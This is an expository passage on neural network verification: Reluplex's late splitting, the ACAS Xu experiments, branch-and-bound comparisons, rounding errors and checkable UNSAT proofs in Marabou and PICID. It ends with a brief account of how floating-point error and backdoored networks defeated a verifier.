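A solver can treat whole-number variables similarly. The solver in *A Practical Approach to SMT(LA(Z))* first lets them take any real value and runs simplex. If simplex finds a contradiction, there is no whole-number solution either. If it finds a solution with x = 2.5, the solver can branch on x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3, which together cover all whole numbers. This solver starts with the methods that need less computation, including one for systems of equations over the integers. It then searches the branches internally for a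 limited time before passing any to the SAT engine.

Reluplex also splits only on constraints that the assignment violates, but it first tries several times to repair the violation. King's solver doesn't try to move x from 3 to 3.1, even though that may be enough to fix the violation. He says that algorithms exist for handling disequalities directly, but that their advantages over simpler techniques are unclear.

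It makes sense to treat ReLUs differently from disequalities. An assignment violates x ≠ 3 only if x is exactly 3, so simplex will often satisfy the disequality by chance. But f = max(0, b) holds only if the two sides are equal, and simplex does nothing to make them equal, so many ReLU pairs are likely to be violated when it first satisfies the bounds. A failed repair adds only pivots and updates, whereas a split can double the remaining search.

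### The 2017 prototype

Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex as a theory solver that could work inside DPLL(T), but they tested it as a program of its own with three components:

1. The simplex engine stores the tableau and performs pivots and updates. They adapted it from GLPK, an open-source solver for linear programming. One of their changes allows the rest of the program to tighten bounds using the rows that GLPK computes.
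2. The Reluplex engine directs the search. It repairs ReLU pairs, including any pivots this requires, and derives bounds.
3. A small SMT core handles the splits on demand.

Without a full SAT engine, one can handle the "or" in the original question by running the solver once for each alternative. The example needs one run with f₂ ≤ −1 and another with t ≥ 1.5, and the property holds if both runs return UNSAT.

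The aircraft controllers have five outputs, so showing that a particular one is always the lowest takes four runs, one for each other output. One of the 2017 properties also lets an input angle lie in either of two separate ranges, which doubles this to eight. Another property requires the lowest output to be one of two permitted outputs. It fails if any of the other three is lower than both, so it takes three runs.

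Separate runs are simple and can proceed in parallel, but a contradiction found in one doesn't help the others. A single DPLL(T) search can reuse a contradiction if it doesn't depend on the alternative being tried.

### Undoing several splits at once

Even with a small core, a solver can benefit from tracing a contradiction to its cause. Katz and colleagues describe a solver that has made eight nested splits when it finds a variable whose lower bound exceeds its upper bound. The contradiction may result directly from the fifth split, even though the solver has only just discovered it. If so, the solver can immediately undo splits 8, 7 and 6 and reconsider split 5. SAT solvers use the same technique, called conflict analysis, and the jump past several splits is known as back-jumping.

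If the solver undid only the eighth split, it would try that neuron's other phase and reach the same contradiction. It would then do the same for the seventh and sixth splits. Three splits produce eight combinations of phases, so in the worst case it would refute seven more branches for the same reason.

To back-jump, the solver must track which splits each bound depends on. A split sets some bounds directly, and a bound derived from a row depends on every split that contributed to the other bounds in that row. When a contradiction appears, the solver collects the splits that the conflicting bounds depend on, and it can safely undo any split more recent than the latest of these.

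In the two-neuron query, for example, when the solver sets f₂ to 0 in the first neuron's active branch, simplex finds no solution because f₁ is at most 1 and t is at least 1.5. These bounds don't depend on the first neuron's phase, so the second neuron must be active in both branches.

Conflict analysis also reduces the work in the earlier example, where ten extra neurons have no influence on the output. A solver that splits on those ten first needs 1,024 refutations if it undoes one split at a time. With back-jumping it needs only one, because the contradiction doesn't depend on any of those splits.

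A full SAT engine can jump back further. Suppose the contradiction in the case with eight splits depends on splits 2 and 5. The SAT engine then learns a clause that forbids this combination of phases. As King explains, it returns to the earliest point at which the new clause would have forced a choice, which here is just after split 2. There the clause forces the neuron of split 5 into its other phase. The jump also undoes splits 3 and 4, although the SAT engine may choose them again. The clause remains in force, so it rules out the same pair of phases in other parts of the search, such as the other branch of split 1. *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli, 2006) describes this kind of search as a set of abstract rules, so that proofs of soundness and termination carry over to solvers with back-jumping and clause learning.

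The 2017 prototype includes conflict analysis and back-jumping. Katz and colleagues listed more advanced conflict analysis as future work to further reduce the number of splits.

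## The aircraft collision-avoidance experiments and an independent comparison

Katz and colleagues tested the prototype on 45 neural networks from an early version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so the experiments tested whether a solver that splits late can avoid enumerating most phase combinations.

### The networks and the settings

ACAS Xu tells an aircraft, the ownship, how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. In 2017, its developers were using a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. Neural networks could replace the table and would take up less than 3 MB. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these cannot cover every input.

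Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, the angle at which it appears, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers fixed the last two and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations of nine times (from 0 to 100 seconds) and five advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs a score for each advisory: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

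Each network has six fully connected hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, so it has 13,000 weights and 305 biases. At four bytes per number, all 45 networks take up about 2.4 MB, which agrees with the reported size. Reluplex represents each network as a tableau with 305 rows and 915 variables: 5 inputs, 600 variables in ReLU pairs, 5 outputs and 305 auxiliary variables.

The solver used the splitting threshold of 5 and the bound-tightening schedule described earlier. It calculated with floating-point numbers instead of exact fractions, and rebuilt the tableau when the rounding error grew too large.

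### Eight satisfiable queries against other solvers

For the first experiment, Katz and colleagues picked two of the networks arbitrarily and wrote eight simple queries, each to check whether a particular output could reach a given value. All eight were satisfiable. They gave the same queries to four SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat) with the if-then-else encoding, and to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, with the mixed-integer encoding. Each solver had four hours per query.

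| Solver | Queries solved | Time for each solved query, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 8, 2, 7, 7, 93, 4, 7, 9 |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Yices | 2 | 1, 37 |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040, 9,780 |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |

Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the three queries it solved. According to Gurobi's logs, it finished quickly whenever it could avoid case splitting and timed out whenever it could not. One would expect this pattern if Reluplex's advantage comes from late splitting.

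The SMT solvers' poor results are harder to interpret. Katz and colleagues attribute them to the solvers' lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic, which is usually at least ten times slower than floating point. A tenfold slowdown would not explain the whole gap, because Reluplex needed at most 93 seconds and the time limit was 14,400 seconds. But exact fractions can grow very long in a large tableau, so the slowdown may have been much greater.

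Gurobi also uses floating point, which makes it the better comparison, but its result depends on the encoding. Katz and colleagues used one very large constant M for all neurons, which leaves the relaxation loose. *Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) used precomputed bounds to choose a separate M for each neuron. With this encoding, Gurobi solved 93 of 188 ACAS Xu queries within two hours, on the more difficult properties of the second experiment. Some of Gurobi's failures in the first experiment may therefore be due to the choice of M.

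### Ten properties of the networks

The second experiment tested ten properties, φ₁ to φ₁₀, that the networks ought to have. As before, UNSAT means that the property holds. Six of the ten are enough to show the range of results:

- φ₁: if the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.
- φ₂: under the same conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score.
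- φ₃: if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict".
- φ₄: the same holds if the intruder is directly ahead and moving away, but more slowly than the ownship.
- φ₇: if the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn.
- φ₈: if the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network advises either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict".

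In the table below, nesting is the largest number of splits on any path through the search tree, averaged over the networks in the row. The times and splits per network are calculated from the published totals.

| Property | Result | Total splits | Splits per network | Nesting | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | 41 UNSAT | 1,522,384 | 37,131 | 47 | 2.7 hours |
| φ₁ | 4 timeouts | – | – | – | – |
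| φ₂ | 35 SAT | 284,515 | 8,129 | 44 | 39 minutes |
| φ₃ | 42 UNSAT | 52,080 | 1,240 | 22 | 11 minutes |
| φ₄ | 42 UNSAT | 23,940 | 570 | 21 | 5 minutes |
| φ₇ | 1 timeout | – | – | – | – |
| φ₈ | 1 SAT | 116,697 | 116,697 | 69 | 11 hours |

The solver also proved φ₂ for one more network, and φ₅, φ₆, φ₉ and φ₁₀ for one network each. The slowest of these, φ₆, took 50 hours and 548,496 splits. Across all ten properties, counting each property-network pair once, the solver found 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples and timed out 5 times.

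The counterexample to φ₈ was an input on which the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to φ₂ showed acceptable behaviour. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so if that advisory was a turn, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away.

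For the single network that satisfies φ₂, the published table lists 88,388 splits in 463 seconds, or about 190 per second. In all the other rows, the solver made between 2 and 5 splits per second. Either this network's branches were unusually easy to close or the table has the wrong split count or time.

Much of the difference between properties probably comes from the size of the input region. φ₃ restricts all five inputs and lets the two angles vary by only about 0.12 and 0.04 radians. φ₁ leaves both angles unrestricted and took 30 times as many splits per network as φ₃. φ₇, on which the solver timed out, covers every angle, every distance up to 60,760 feet and nearly all speeds.

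A third experiment isolates this effect better, because only the size of the region changes. Katz and colleagues took one network and five arbitrary inputs, and asked whether the advisory could change if each input value moved by at most δ. For one of the five points the answer was always UNSAT:

| δ | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds | 6 | 221 | 1,331 | 4,344 | 14,560 |

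A tenfold increase in δ made the proof take more than 2,000 times as long. A larger region gives looser bounds on every neuron, so tightening can determine fewer phases before the solver has to split. Satisfiable queries may not follow this trend, since a larger region may contain more solutions. At another point, the solver found an input with a different advisory in 24 seconds for δ = 0.05, but took 609 seconds to show that none existed for δ = 0.025.

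### How much of this was due to repair

The nesting depth in the table of properties ranges from 21 to 69, or 7% to 23% of the 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues conclude that Reluplex did not split on many of the ReLUs. This is true of any single path from the original query to a closed branch, but less certain for the whole search, because different branches can split on different ReLUs and the nesting depth doesn't measure how many were split on across the tree.

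The number of splits is better evidence that the solver skipped most of the cases. If every path for φ₄ had reached a depth of 21, the tree would have contained about 2.1 million splits. The solver made 570 per network, so most branches must have closed much earlier.

Repairs cannot refute a branch, as the |x| query showed, so the savings in the 130 proofs must have come from the linear relaxation, bound tightening and back-jumping. The measured nesting fits the earlier observation that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, or 30 here, tightening often eliminated the rest. Repairs could still help indirectly, by affecting which pairs are split on and through the pivots they cause.

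When a query is satisfiable, repair alone can find the answer. It may have done so for the eight queries in the first experiment, where Reluplex took seconds, but the published results do not include their split counts. Repair was rarely enough on the harder properties. The solver made an average of 8,129 splits before it found each counterexample to φ₂, and the counterexample to φ₈ required the deepest nesting of splits.

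One could measure what repair contributes by running Reluplex on the same queries with different splitting thresholds, including one so low that the solver splits on the first broken pair it sees. Katz and colleagues published no such comparison. They also never switched off repair, bound tightening and back-jumping one at a time, so their experiments show what the combination could do in 2017 but not how much each part contributed. Comparing Reluplex with the four SMT solvers and Gurobi does not isolate the effect of repair either, because those solvers differ from Reluplex in too many other ways.

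### Reluplex as branch and bound

Comparing Reluplex with solvers that share some of its parts gives a partial answer. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, the paper that classified Reluplex as branch and bound, aimed to make such comparisons possible. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) develops this view in more detail.

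They first turn verification into a minimisation problem. Extra layers at the end of the network combine the outputs into a single number, which is positive whenever the property holds. If its minimum is above 0, the property is proved. For the |x| network with x between −1 and 1, the number for the property y < 1.5 is 1.5 − y. Its minimum is 0.5, so the property holds.

Branch and bound bounds the minimum from above and below. Evaluating the network on any input gives an upper bound, and if this is negative, the input is a counterexample. The solver gets a lower bound from a relaxation of the problem and can discard the branch if that bound is positive. Otherwise, it divides the branch and repeats the process.

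Reluplex's steps have counterparts in this scheme, although it doesn't calculate a minimum. The simplex test of the relaxation takes the place of the lower bound. If the relaxation has no solution that violates the property, Reluplex closes the branch. Repair corresponds to the search for an upper bound below 0, since a successful repair ends in a counterexample. The splitting rule divides the branch, using each ReLU's repair count as a heuristic for choosing which one to split. The SMT core sets the order in which the solver visits branches and, as far as Bunel and colleagues know, gives none of them priority.

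They consider the relaxation a weak point. For a neuron whose b lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, they write Reluplex's relaxation as

f ≥ b, f ≥ 0 and f ≤ u

They compare this with Planet, a solver that Rüdiger Ehlers published in 2017. Planet keeps the first two inequalities but replaces the third with

f ≤ u·(b − l)/(u − l)

This is the straight line from the point b = l, f = 0 to the point b = u, f = u. The three inequalities form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. With l = −1 and u = 1, the triangle has an area of 0.5, while Reluplex's region has an area of 1.5. The area of Reluplex's region may be even larger, because the 2017 calculus has no rule that adds f ≥ b to the tableau, and its example tableau has no such row. Without that inequality, the region is a rectangle with an area of 2.

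The difference is large enough to settle the |x| query on which repair cycles. There b₁ = x and b₂ = −x, so Planet's inequalities give

f₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and f₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding them gives y = f₁ + f₂ ≤ 1, so simplex can rule out y ≥ 1.5 without repairs or splits. The lower bound on the minimum is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is exact. Reluplex's relaxation allows f₁ = f₂ = 1 at x = 0, so its lower bound is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the branch stays open. The same inequalities also refute the four-neuron query without a split, because they limit the output to 2 and the query requires at least 2.5.

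Tighter relaxations require more computation. Planet's third inequality adds a row for every undecided neuron, and its coefficients depend on the bounds l and u. If a split narrows these bounds, the solver can keep the old, looser row or build a new one. Planet builds its relaxation once, whereas the methods Bunel and colleagues propose rebuild some or all of it in each branch.

On a sample of 20 ACAS Xu properties, Reluplex took an average of 0.30 seconds per branch and Planet took 0.0015 seconds. One of the comparison's own methods, reluBaB, splits on ReLUs like Reluplex but recalculates all the bounds in every branch. It averaged 1.69 seconds per branch but made up for this by visiting far fewer branches.

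### Measured times and solved queries

In their first comparison, from 2017, Bunel and colleagues ran Reluplex, Planet, Gurobi with the mixed-integer encoding, and their own branch-and-bound method, BaB. BaB splits on inputs instead of ReLUs. It halves the widest input range and builds a new version of Planet's relaxation for each half. It looks for counterexamples by evaluating the network at random inputs. Each solver had two hours per query on a single processor core.

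The independent comparison used three benchmarks. The first has 188 queries from the ACAS Xu properties. The second, CollisionDetection, came with Planet and has 500 queries on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The third, TwinStream, was generated for the comparison. Its 81 networks have random weights and two identical halves whose outputs cancel, so the final output is always a fixed positive number. The query is whether the output can be negative or zero, so the correct answer is always UNSAT.

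| | Reluplex | Planet | Mixed-integer (Gurobi) | BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, solved out of 188 | 150 | 87 | 93 | 157 |
| Average time, SAT (seconds) | 2,078 | 7,200 | 6,014 | 128 |
| Average time, UNSAT (seconds) | 1,868 | 2,533 | 2,708 | 734 |
| CollisionDetection, solved out of 500 | 497 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Average time, SAT (seconds) | 1.14 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 5.27 |
| Average time, UNSAT (seconds) | 1.17 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 29.05 |
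| TwinStream, solved out of 81 | 43 | 51 | 53 | 23 |
| Average time (seconds) | 2,062 | 2,879 | 2,647 | 5,248 |

The ACAS Xu averages leave out 26 queries that no solver could answer. Each timeout counts as 7,200 seconds, so the averages understate the running times of solvers that timed out often. Rounding errors led Reluplex to give wrong answers, rather than time out, on all the CollisionDetection queries it failed to solve and on some of those in TwinStream.

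On ACAS Xu, Reluplex solved almost as many queries as BaB and far more than the other two. The comparison with Planet is the most informative about late splitting. Both programs split on ReLUs and solve their linear problems with the open-source solver GLPK. But Planet uses a SAT engine to choose phases from the start, and it found none of the ACAS Xu counterexamples within the time limit. Bunel and colleagues suggest that choosing phases early is a disadvantage with so many ReLUs. If so, late splitting helped Reluplex do better despite its looser relaxation. But the two programs also update their bounds differently, so late splitting may not be the only reason.

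The advantage disappears on the other benchmarks. On CollisionDetection, which has far fewer neurons, Planet was about twice as fast as Reluplex on satisfiable queries and six times as fast on unsatisfiable ones. Reluplex had a handicap there, because the network contains max-pooling units, which output the largest of several values. Reluplex had no rule for these, so Bunel and colleagues replaced each maximum of two values with ReLUs:

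max(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂ − l, 0) + l

where l is a lower bound of x₂. Each such maximum adds two ReLU pairs. On TwinStream, where every neuron has an exact double in the other half, the two methods that represent phases explicitly from the start did best. BaB did worst, so tight bounds and input splitting are no guarantee of success either.

BaB's largest lead was on satisfiable ACAS Xu queries, which it solved about 16 times as fast as Reluplex on average. Bunel and colleagues think that random sampling works well here because the networks have only five inputs. If so, repair was a slow way to find counterexamples on the networks that made Reluplex known. Random sampling tries inputs without using the tableau, but each trial requires only one evaluation of the network, whereas a repair can require a series of pivots in a tableau with 305 rows.

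The gap widened in the 2020 comparison. Reluplex again solved about 79% of the ACAS Xu queries in two hours. BaBSB, an improved version of BaB, solved 98% in one hour and reached Reluplex's success rate in roughly a hundredth of the time. Before each split, BaBSB estimates how much splitting on each input would raise the lower bound, then splits on the input with the highest estimate. On the sample of 20 properties, this reduced the number of branches by about a factor of ten compared with BaB. Bunel and colleagues warn that their methods used Gurobi for linear problems, which may be faster than the GLPK solver inside Reluplex and Planet, so part of the speed-up may come from the solver rather than the method. The solver doesn't explain why BaBSB needed fewer branches than BaB, though, because both used Gurobi.

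Bunel and colleagues also tried larger networks that classify images of handwritten digits, with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs. They started with easy queries, which Gurobi could solve within 100 seconds using the mixed-integer encoding. Reluplex, Planet and reluBaB solved none of these within that limit. Methods that split on inputs also struggled, because the images have 784 pixels. The most successful method, BaBSR, splits on ReLUs exactly as Reluplex does, but it chooses the ReLU by estimating how much the split would raise the lower bound. Bunel and colleagues attribute its success mainly to this choice. Reluplex chooses by repair count, which is a rougher guide because it does not reflect the lower bound.

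ACAS Xu queries have since become much easier to solve. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists many that several tools each answered in 1 to 100 seconds.

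## Rounding errors and proofs that can be checked

The soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic, in which pivots preserve the solutions of the equations and the assignment always satisfies the tableau. The prototype that Katz and colleagues ran on the ACAS Xu networks used double-precision floating point, which keeps about 16 significant digits, so both properties held only approximately. They accepted this because a large network can require millions of pivots, and exact fractions may have very long numerators and denominators.

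### How the prototype limited rounding error

A pivot divides one row by a coefficient and substitutes the result into other rows. The computer rounds after each operation, and the next pivot starts from the rounded coefficients. Each error is tiny, but dividing by a small coefficient can magnify it. In double precision, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. If this number were a coefficient in the tableau, the solver could treat it as non-zero and pivot on it, which would multiply the rest of the row by about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. Simplex programs therefore avoid pivots on extremely small coefficients where possible, and the prototype did the same.

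It also measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots. It inserted the current values into the initial tableau T₀, recomputed the variables that were basic there, and added up the differences from their current values:

error = Σᵢ |α(xᵢ) − Σⱼ T₀ᵢⱼ·α(xⱼ)|  (xᵢ basic in T₀, xⱼ non-basic in T₀)

In the two-neuron network, the first row of T₀ is a₁ = −x + b₁. If the current values were x = 0.5, b₁ = 0.5000002 and a₁ = 0, this row would add 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the error.

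If the sum exceeded 10⁻⁶, the prototype rebuilt the tableau from T₀, using a short series of pivots to reach the current set of basic variables. An ACAS Xu tableau has 305 rows before any phase equations are added, so 305 pivots are enough to replace all its basic variables. These pivots also introduce rounding errors, but far fewer than the thousands of pivots they replace. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds.

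Katz and colleagues state that this technique increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness. One reason is that the solver can close a branch between two checks. Another is that the formula measures errors in the assignment, while an UNSAT answer also depends on coefficients and bounds. They describe restoring only the coefficients, so a bound derived earlier from an inaccurate row might remain in force. Bunel and colleagues got wrong answers from Reluplex on other benchmarks, which confirms that the risk was real.

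### Checking SAT and UNSAT answers

Evaluating the network at the reported input is enough to check a SAT answer, whatever errors occurred during the search.

An UNSAT answer is a claim about every allowed input, so checking it requires a certificate, a record from which a simpler program can confirm the result. Certificates can be very long. Isac, Barrett and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) that a method that always produced certificates of polynomial size would prove that NP = coNP, settling a major open problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that, in practice, the size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons.

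The certificate is a tree with the same splits as the search. Each leaf contains a list of weights, one for each equation. Multiplying the equations by their weights and adding them gives a new equation

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ = 0

The largest value that the bounds allow for the left-hand side is

Σ cⱼ·uⱼ (over all j with cⱼ > 0) + Σ cⱼ·lⱼ (over all j with cⱼ < 0)

If this number is negative, the left-hand side cannot be 0, so the leaf has no solution. Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable weights exist for every leaf whose equations and bounds are contradictory.

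### A certificate for the |x| query

In the |x| query, x is between −1 and 1, y is between 1.5 and 2, and f₁ and f₂ are between 0 and 1. With the auxiliary variables set to 0, the network equations are

(1) b₁ − x = 0
(2) b₂ + x = 0
(3) y − f₁ − f₂ = 0

In the active branch of the first neuron, the split adds b₁ ≥ 0 and

(4) f₁ − b₁ = 0

These equations and bounds still have a solution, so no weights can refute this branch yet. The certificate therefore splits on the second neuron, which gives two leaves. In the inactive leaf, f₂ = 0. In the active leaf, b₂ ≥ 0 and

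(5) f₂ − b₂ = 0

| Leaf | Weights | Left-hand side of the sum | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second neuron inactive | −1 for equation 3, 0 for the others | f₁ + f₂ − y | 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| Second neuron active | −1 for all five | −y | −1.5 |

Both values are negative, which refutes the active branch. The first neuron's inactive branch needs only one leaf, which uses the weights from the first row of the table. In that leaf, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is at most 1, so the largest value is again −0.5.

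The solver can get these weights without a search, from the row without slack when simplex closed the last leaf in the earlier run. That row was a₅ = y − a₁ − a₂ − a₃ − a₄. Each auxiliary variable stands for the left-hand side of one equation, so the row means the five left-hand sides add up to y. Reversing the signs gives the weights in the table.

None of the solver's ten repairs in that run appears in the certificate, because a repair changes only the assignment, and the certificate contains only splits, equations, bounds and weights. A solver with a higher threshold would have made more repairs but could have produced the same certificate. So could a solver that split on both neurons immediately. Repairs can still affect the shape of the tree, because the solver uses the number of repairs to each pair to decide which pairs to split on.

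Bound tightening can replace the second split. Adding equations 1 to 4 gives b₂ + y − f₂ = 0, so b₂ = f₂ − y is at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The second neuron must therefore be inactive, which lowers the upper bound of f₂ to 0. Equation 3 then gives the same contradiction as in the first row of the table.

The step from b₂ ≤ −0.5 to f₂ ≤ 0 depends on the ReLU, so weights alone cannot justify it. The certificate records the step as a lemma consisting of the bound on b₂, the weights that prove it, the new bound on f₂, and the ReLU rule that connects the two bounds. The checking program has a fixed list of permitted rules.

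### Producing proofs in Marabou

In 2017, Katz and colleagues listed externally checkable proofs as future work. Isac and colleagues added them in 2022 to Marabou, a later solver that also combines simplex with splitting.

Their main difficulty was bound tightening. A single simplex run can tighten bounds many thousands of times, and most of the results may play no part in the final contradiction, so storing a proof of each one would waste memory. Instead, they keep two lists of weights for every variable xᵢ: U(xᵢ) explains its current upper bound and L(xᵢ) its current lower bound. When the solver derives a new upper bound from the row of xᵢ, it updates the list:

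U(xᵢ) = Σ Tᵢⱼ·U(xⱼ) (over all j with Tᵢⱼ > 0) + Σ Tᵢⱼ·L(xⱼ) (over all j with Tᵢⱼ < 0) + r

Here r contains the weights that combine the original equations into the row. Lower bounds work the same way, with U and L swapped on the right-hand side. If the lower bound of xᵢ exceeds its upper bound, the weights for the leaf are U(xᵢ) − L(xᵢ).

In the active branch above, a solver might derive f₁ ≥ 0.5, b₁ ≥ 0.5, x ≥ 0.5 and finally b₂ ≤ −0.5. The list for the last bound combines equations 1 to 4 directly, so the certificate can leave out the three intermediate bounds. However, the lists take up space, and with 915 variables and 305 equations, as in the 2017 tableau, they would hold about 560,000 numbers.

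The checker goes through the tree from the root. It confirms that each split covers both phases of a ReLU in the query, verifies the lemmas, and tests the weights at each leaf. It does no pivoting or division, so it is much simpler than the solver and less prone to rounding errors.

Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of the 180 queries, and its proofs contained more than 1.46 million leaves. The checker rejected 77 of these leaves but fully certified 97 of the 113 queries (86%). The researchers passed the rejected leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with exact arithmetic, which confirmed in less than 20 seconds each that all of them were unsatisfiable. Marabou had therefore classified these leaves correctly but recorded incorrect weights for them.

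Its predecessor CVC4 had solved none of the simple ACAS Xu queries in the 2017 comparison. Exact arithmetic is evidently much more practical for a leaf, where the solver has already made the necessary splits. This suggests using a fast floating-point solver for the search and an exact solver for the few leaves whose proofs fail.

Producing proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average, and checking a proof usually took considerably less time than solving the query. However, Isac and colleagues had to switch off the bound-tightening methods that did not yet support proofs, and the 5.7% probably does not include the resulting slowdown. The proofs do not cover preprocessing, which simplifies the query before the search begins. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that proof production still worked with only some of the solver's features.

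### A checker with its own proof

The 2022 checker was a C++ program that used floating point, so it could make rounding errors too. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a checker that uses exact arithmetic and is written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Because the program and the proofs about it are in the same language, the proofs apply to the code that runs.

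Two main facts about the checker have been proved in Imandra. The first is that if the checker finds a weighted sum that is always negative, the corresponding system of equations and inequalities has no solution. The second is that if that system has no solution, the linear problem at the leaf has none either. The checker's correctness does not depend on the other half of Farkas' lemma, that suitable weights always exist, because a checker only has to be right when it accepts a proof.

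For a tree to be correct, its splits must also cover every case and its lemmas must follow from the ReLU constraints. Desmartin and colleagues proved several properties of the code that handles these parts, but left full certification of the program for later. The new checker is more reliable than the C++ checker but scales somewhat less well, although they believe that better data structures could improve its performance.

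### Learning clauses from proofs

A certificate also shows which splits caused a contradiction. In the leaf where the first neuron is active and the second inactive, the sum f₁ + f₂ − y uses only one bound from a split, f₂ ≤ 0, so the SAT engine can learn the clause that the second neuron is active.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver built on this idea. It combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL, which chooses the phases. The solver includes the equation c = f − b for every ReLU from the start, so choosing a phase changes only bounds. An active neuron has an upper bound of 0 on c, and an inactive one has an upper bound of 0 on f.

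When Marabou refutes a set of choices, PICID examines each bound with a non-zero coefficient in the weighted sum. A bound from the original query adds nothing to the clause. If the bound comes from a phase choice, PICID adds the opposite choice to the clause. If it comes from a lemma, PICID examines the lemma's proof in the same way. It considers only lemmas that the solver learned earlier, so the process always ends.

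For the |x| query, the three leaves give three clauses:

- the first neuron is active
- the second neuron is active
- at least one of the two is inactive

No choice of phases satisfies all three, so the SAT engine can conclude that the query is UNSAT.

Simplex may use more lemmas than it needs, which can add unnecessary phase choices to the clause. PICID therefore removes the extra lemmas with a method adapted from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025). The 2017 prototype already traced contradictions to splits, but it used this information for back-jumping.

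PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, and an independent program called Carcara checks them in exact arithmetic. If Marabou finds that the weights for a leaf don't produce a contradiction, PICID marks that step as a hole in the proof.

On 180 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 90 minutes each, Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that also writes Alethe proofs, and with NeuralSAT, a faster solver that produces less detailed proofs:

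| | SAT answers | UNSAT answers | UNSAT answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou with Alethe proofs | 40 | 82 | 82 |
| PICID | 42 | 95 | 94 |
| PICID on 16 cores | 45 | 110 | 98 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 135 | 58 |

The proofs are missing for different reasons. One PICID proof had a hole, and on 16 cores another 11 exceeded the checker's time or memory limit. For NeuralSAT, 22 proofs exceeded the limits and 55 were never produced. NeuralSAT's checker uses floating point, so the proofs it accepts are weaker evidence than those Carcara accepted.

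On unsatisfiable queries across four benchmarks, PICID without parallel processing was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as the Marabou baseline. Results on satisfiable queries were mixed. On a benchmark of handwritten digits, PICID solved 25 satisfiable queries, compared with 36 for the baseline. The difference fits the purpose of learned clauses, which rule out regions without solutions but don't directly find one. But PICID also changed how the solver chooses splits, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clause learning.

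The proofs also exposed errors. On one query from a benchmark called Cersyve, PICID answered UNSAT although Marabou had found a solution. PICID's proof had holes in the parts of the search that could have caused the wrong answer, and numerical instability is a possible explanation. Carcara rejected the proofs of two other UNSAT answers from the same benchmark.

### Rounding in the network itself

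Even a perfect certificate proves a property only of the network as computed in exact real arithmetic. The program that runs the network also rounds, so its output can differ from the exact one.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to contradict MIPVerify, a verifier that encodes the network as a mixed-integer problem and solves it with Gurobi in double precision. They worked with image classifiers and searched for an image that MIPVerify declared safe but that the actual program misclassified after a permitted change. The search had three steps:

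1. They darkened a correctly classified image until MIPVerify could only just confirm that no permitted change would alter its label.
2. They used MIPVerify to find a permitted change that brought the network as close as possible to a different label.
3. They made random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the pixel values, staying within the permitted range, until the program running the network gave a different label.

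They found such images for several standard ways of running the same network on ordinary processors and graphics cards. Each way rounds differently, so each needed its own images. MIPVerify had reported that no such images existed.

A Farkas certificate would not have prevented this, because the exact network may well have been safe by a tiny margin. Jia and Rinard argue that a verifier must also model the rounding in the deployed program, or at least allow for it conservatively. One option is to require a safety margin larger than the program's largest possible rounding error, but this needs a proven bound on that error. Another is to use quantised networks, which avoid floating point.

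An attacker who designs the network does not need images with such narrow margins. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks with backdoors, hidden behaviour that depends on details of the floating-point calculation. MIPVerify failed to detect two of these backdoors and wrongly reported that the networks classified 97% of the test images robustly.

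## From repairing one ReLU at a time to minimising total violation

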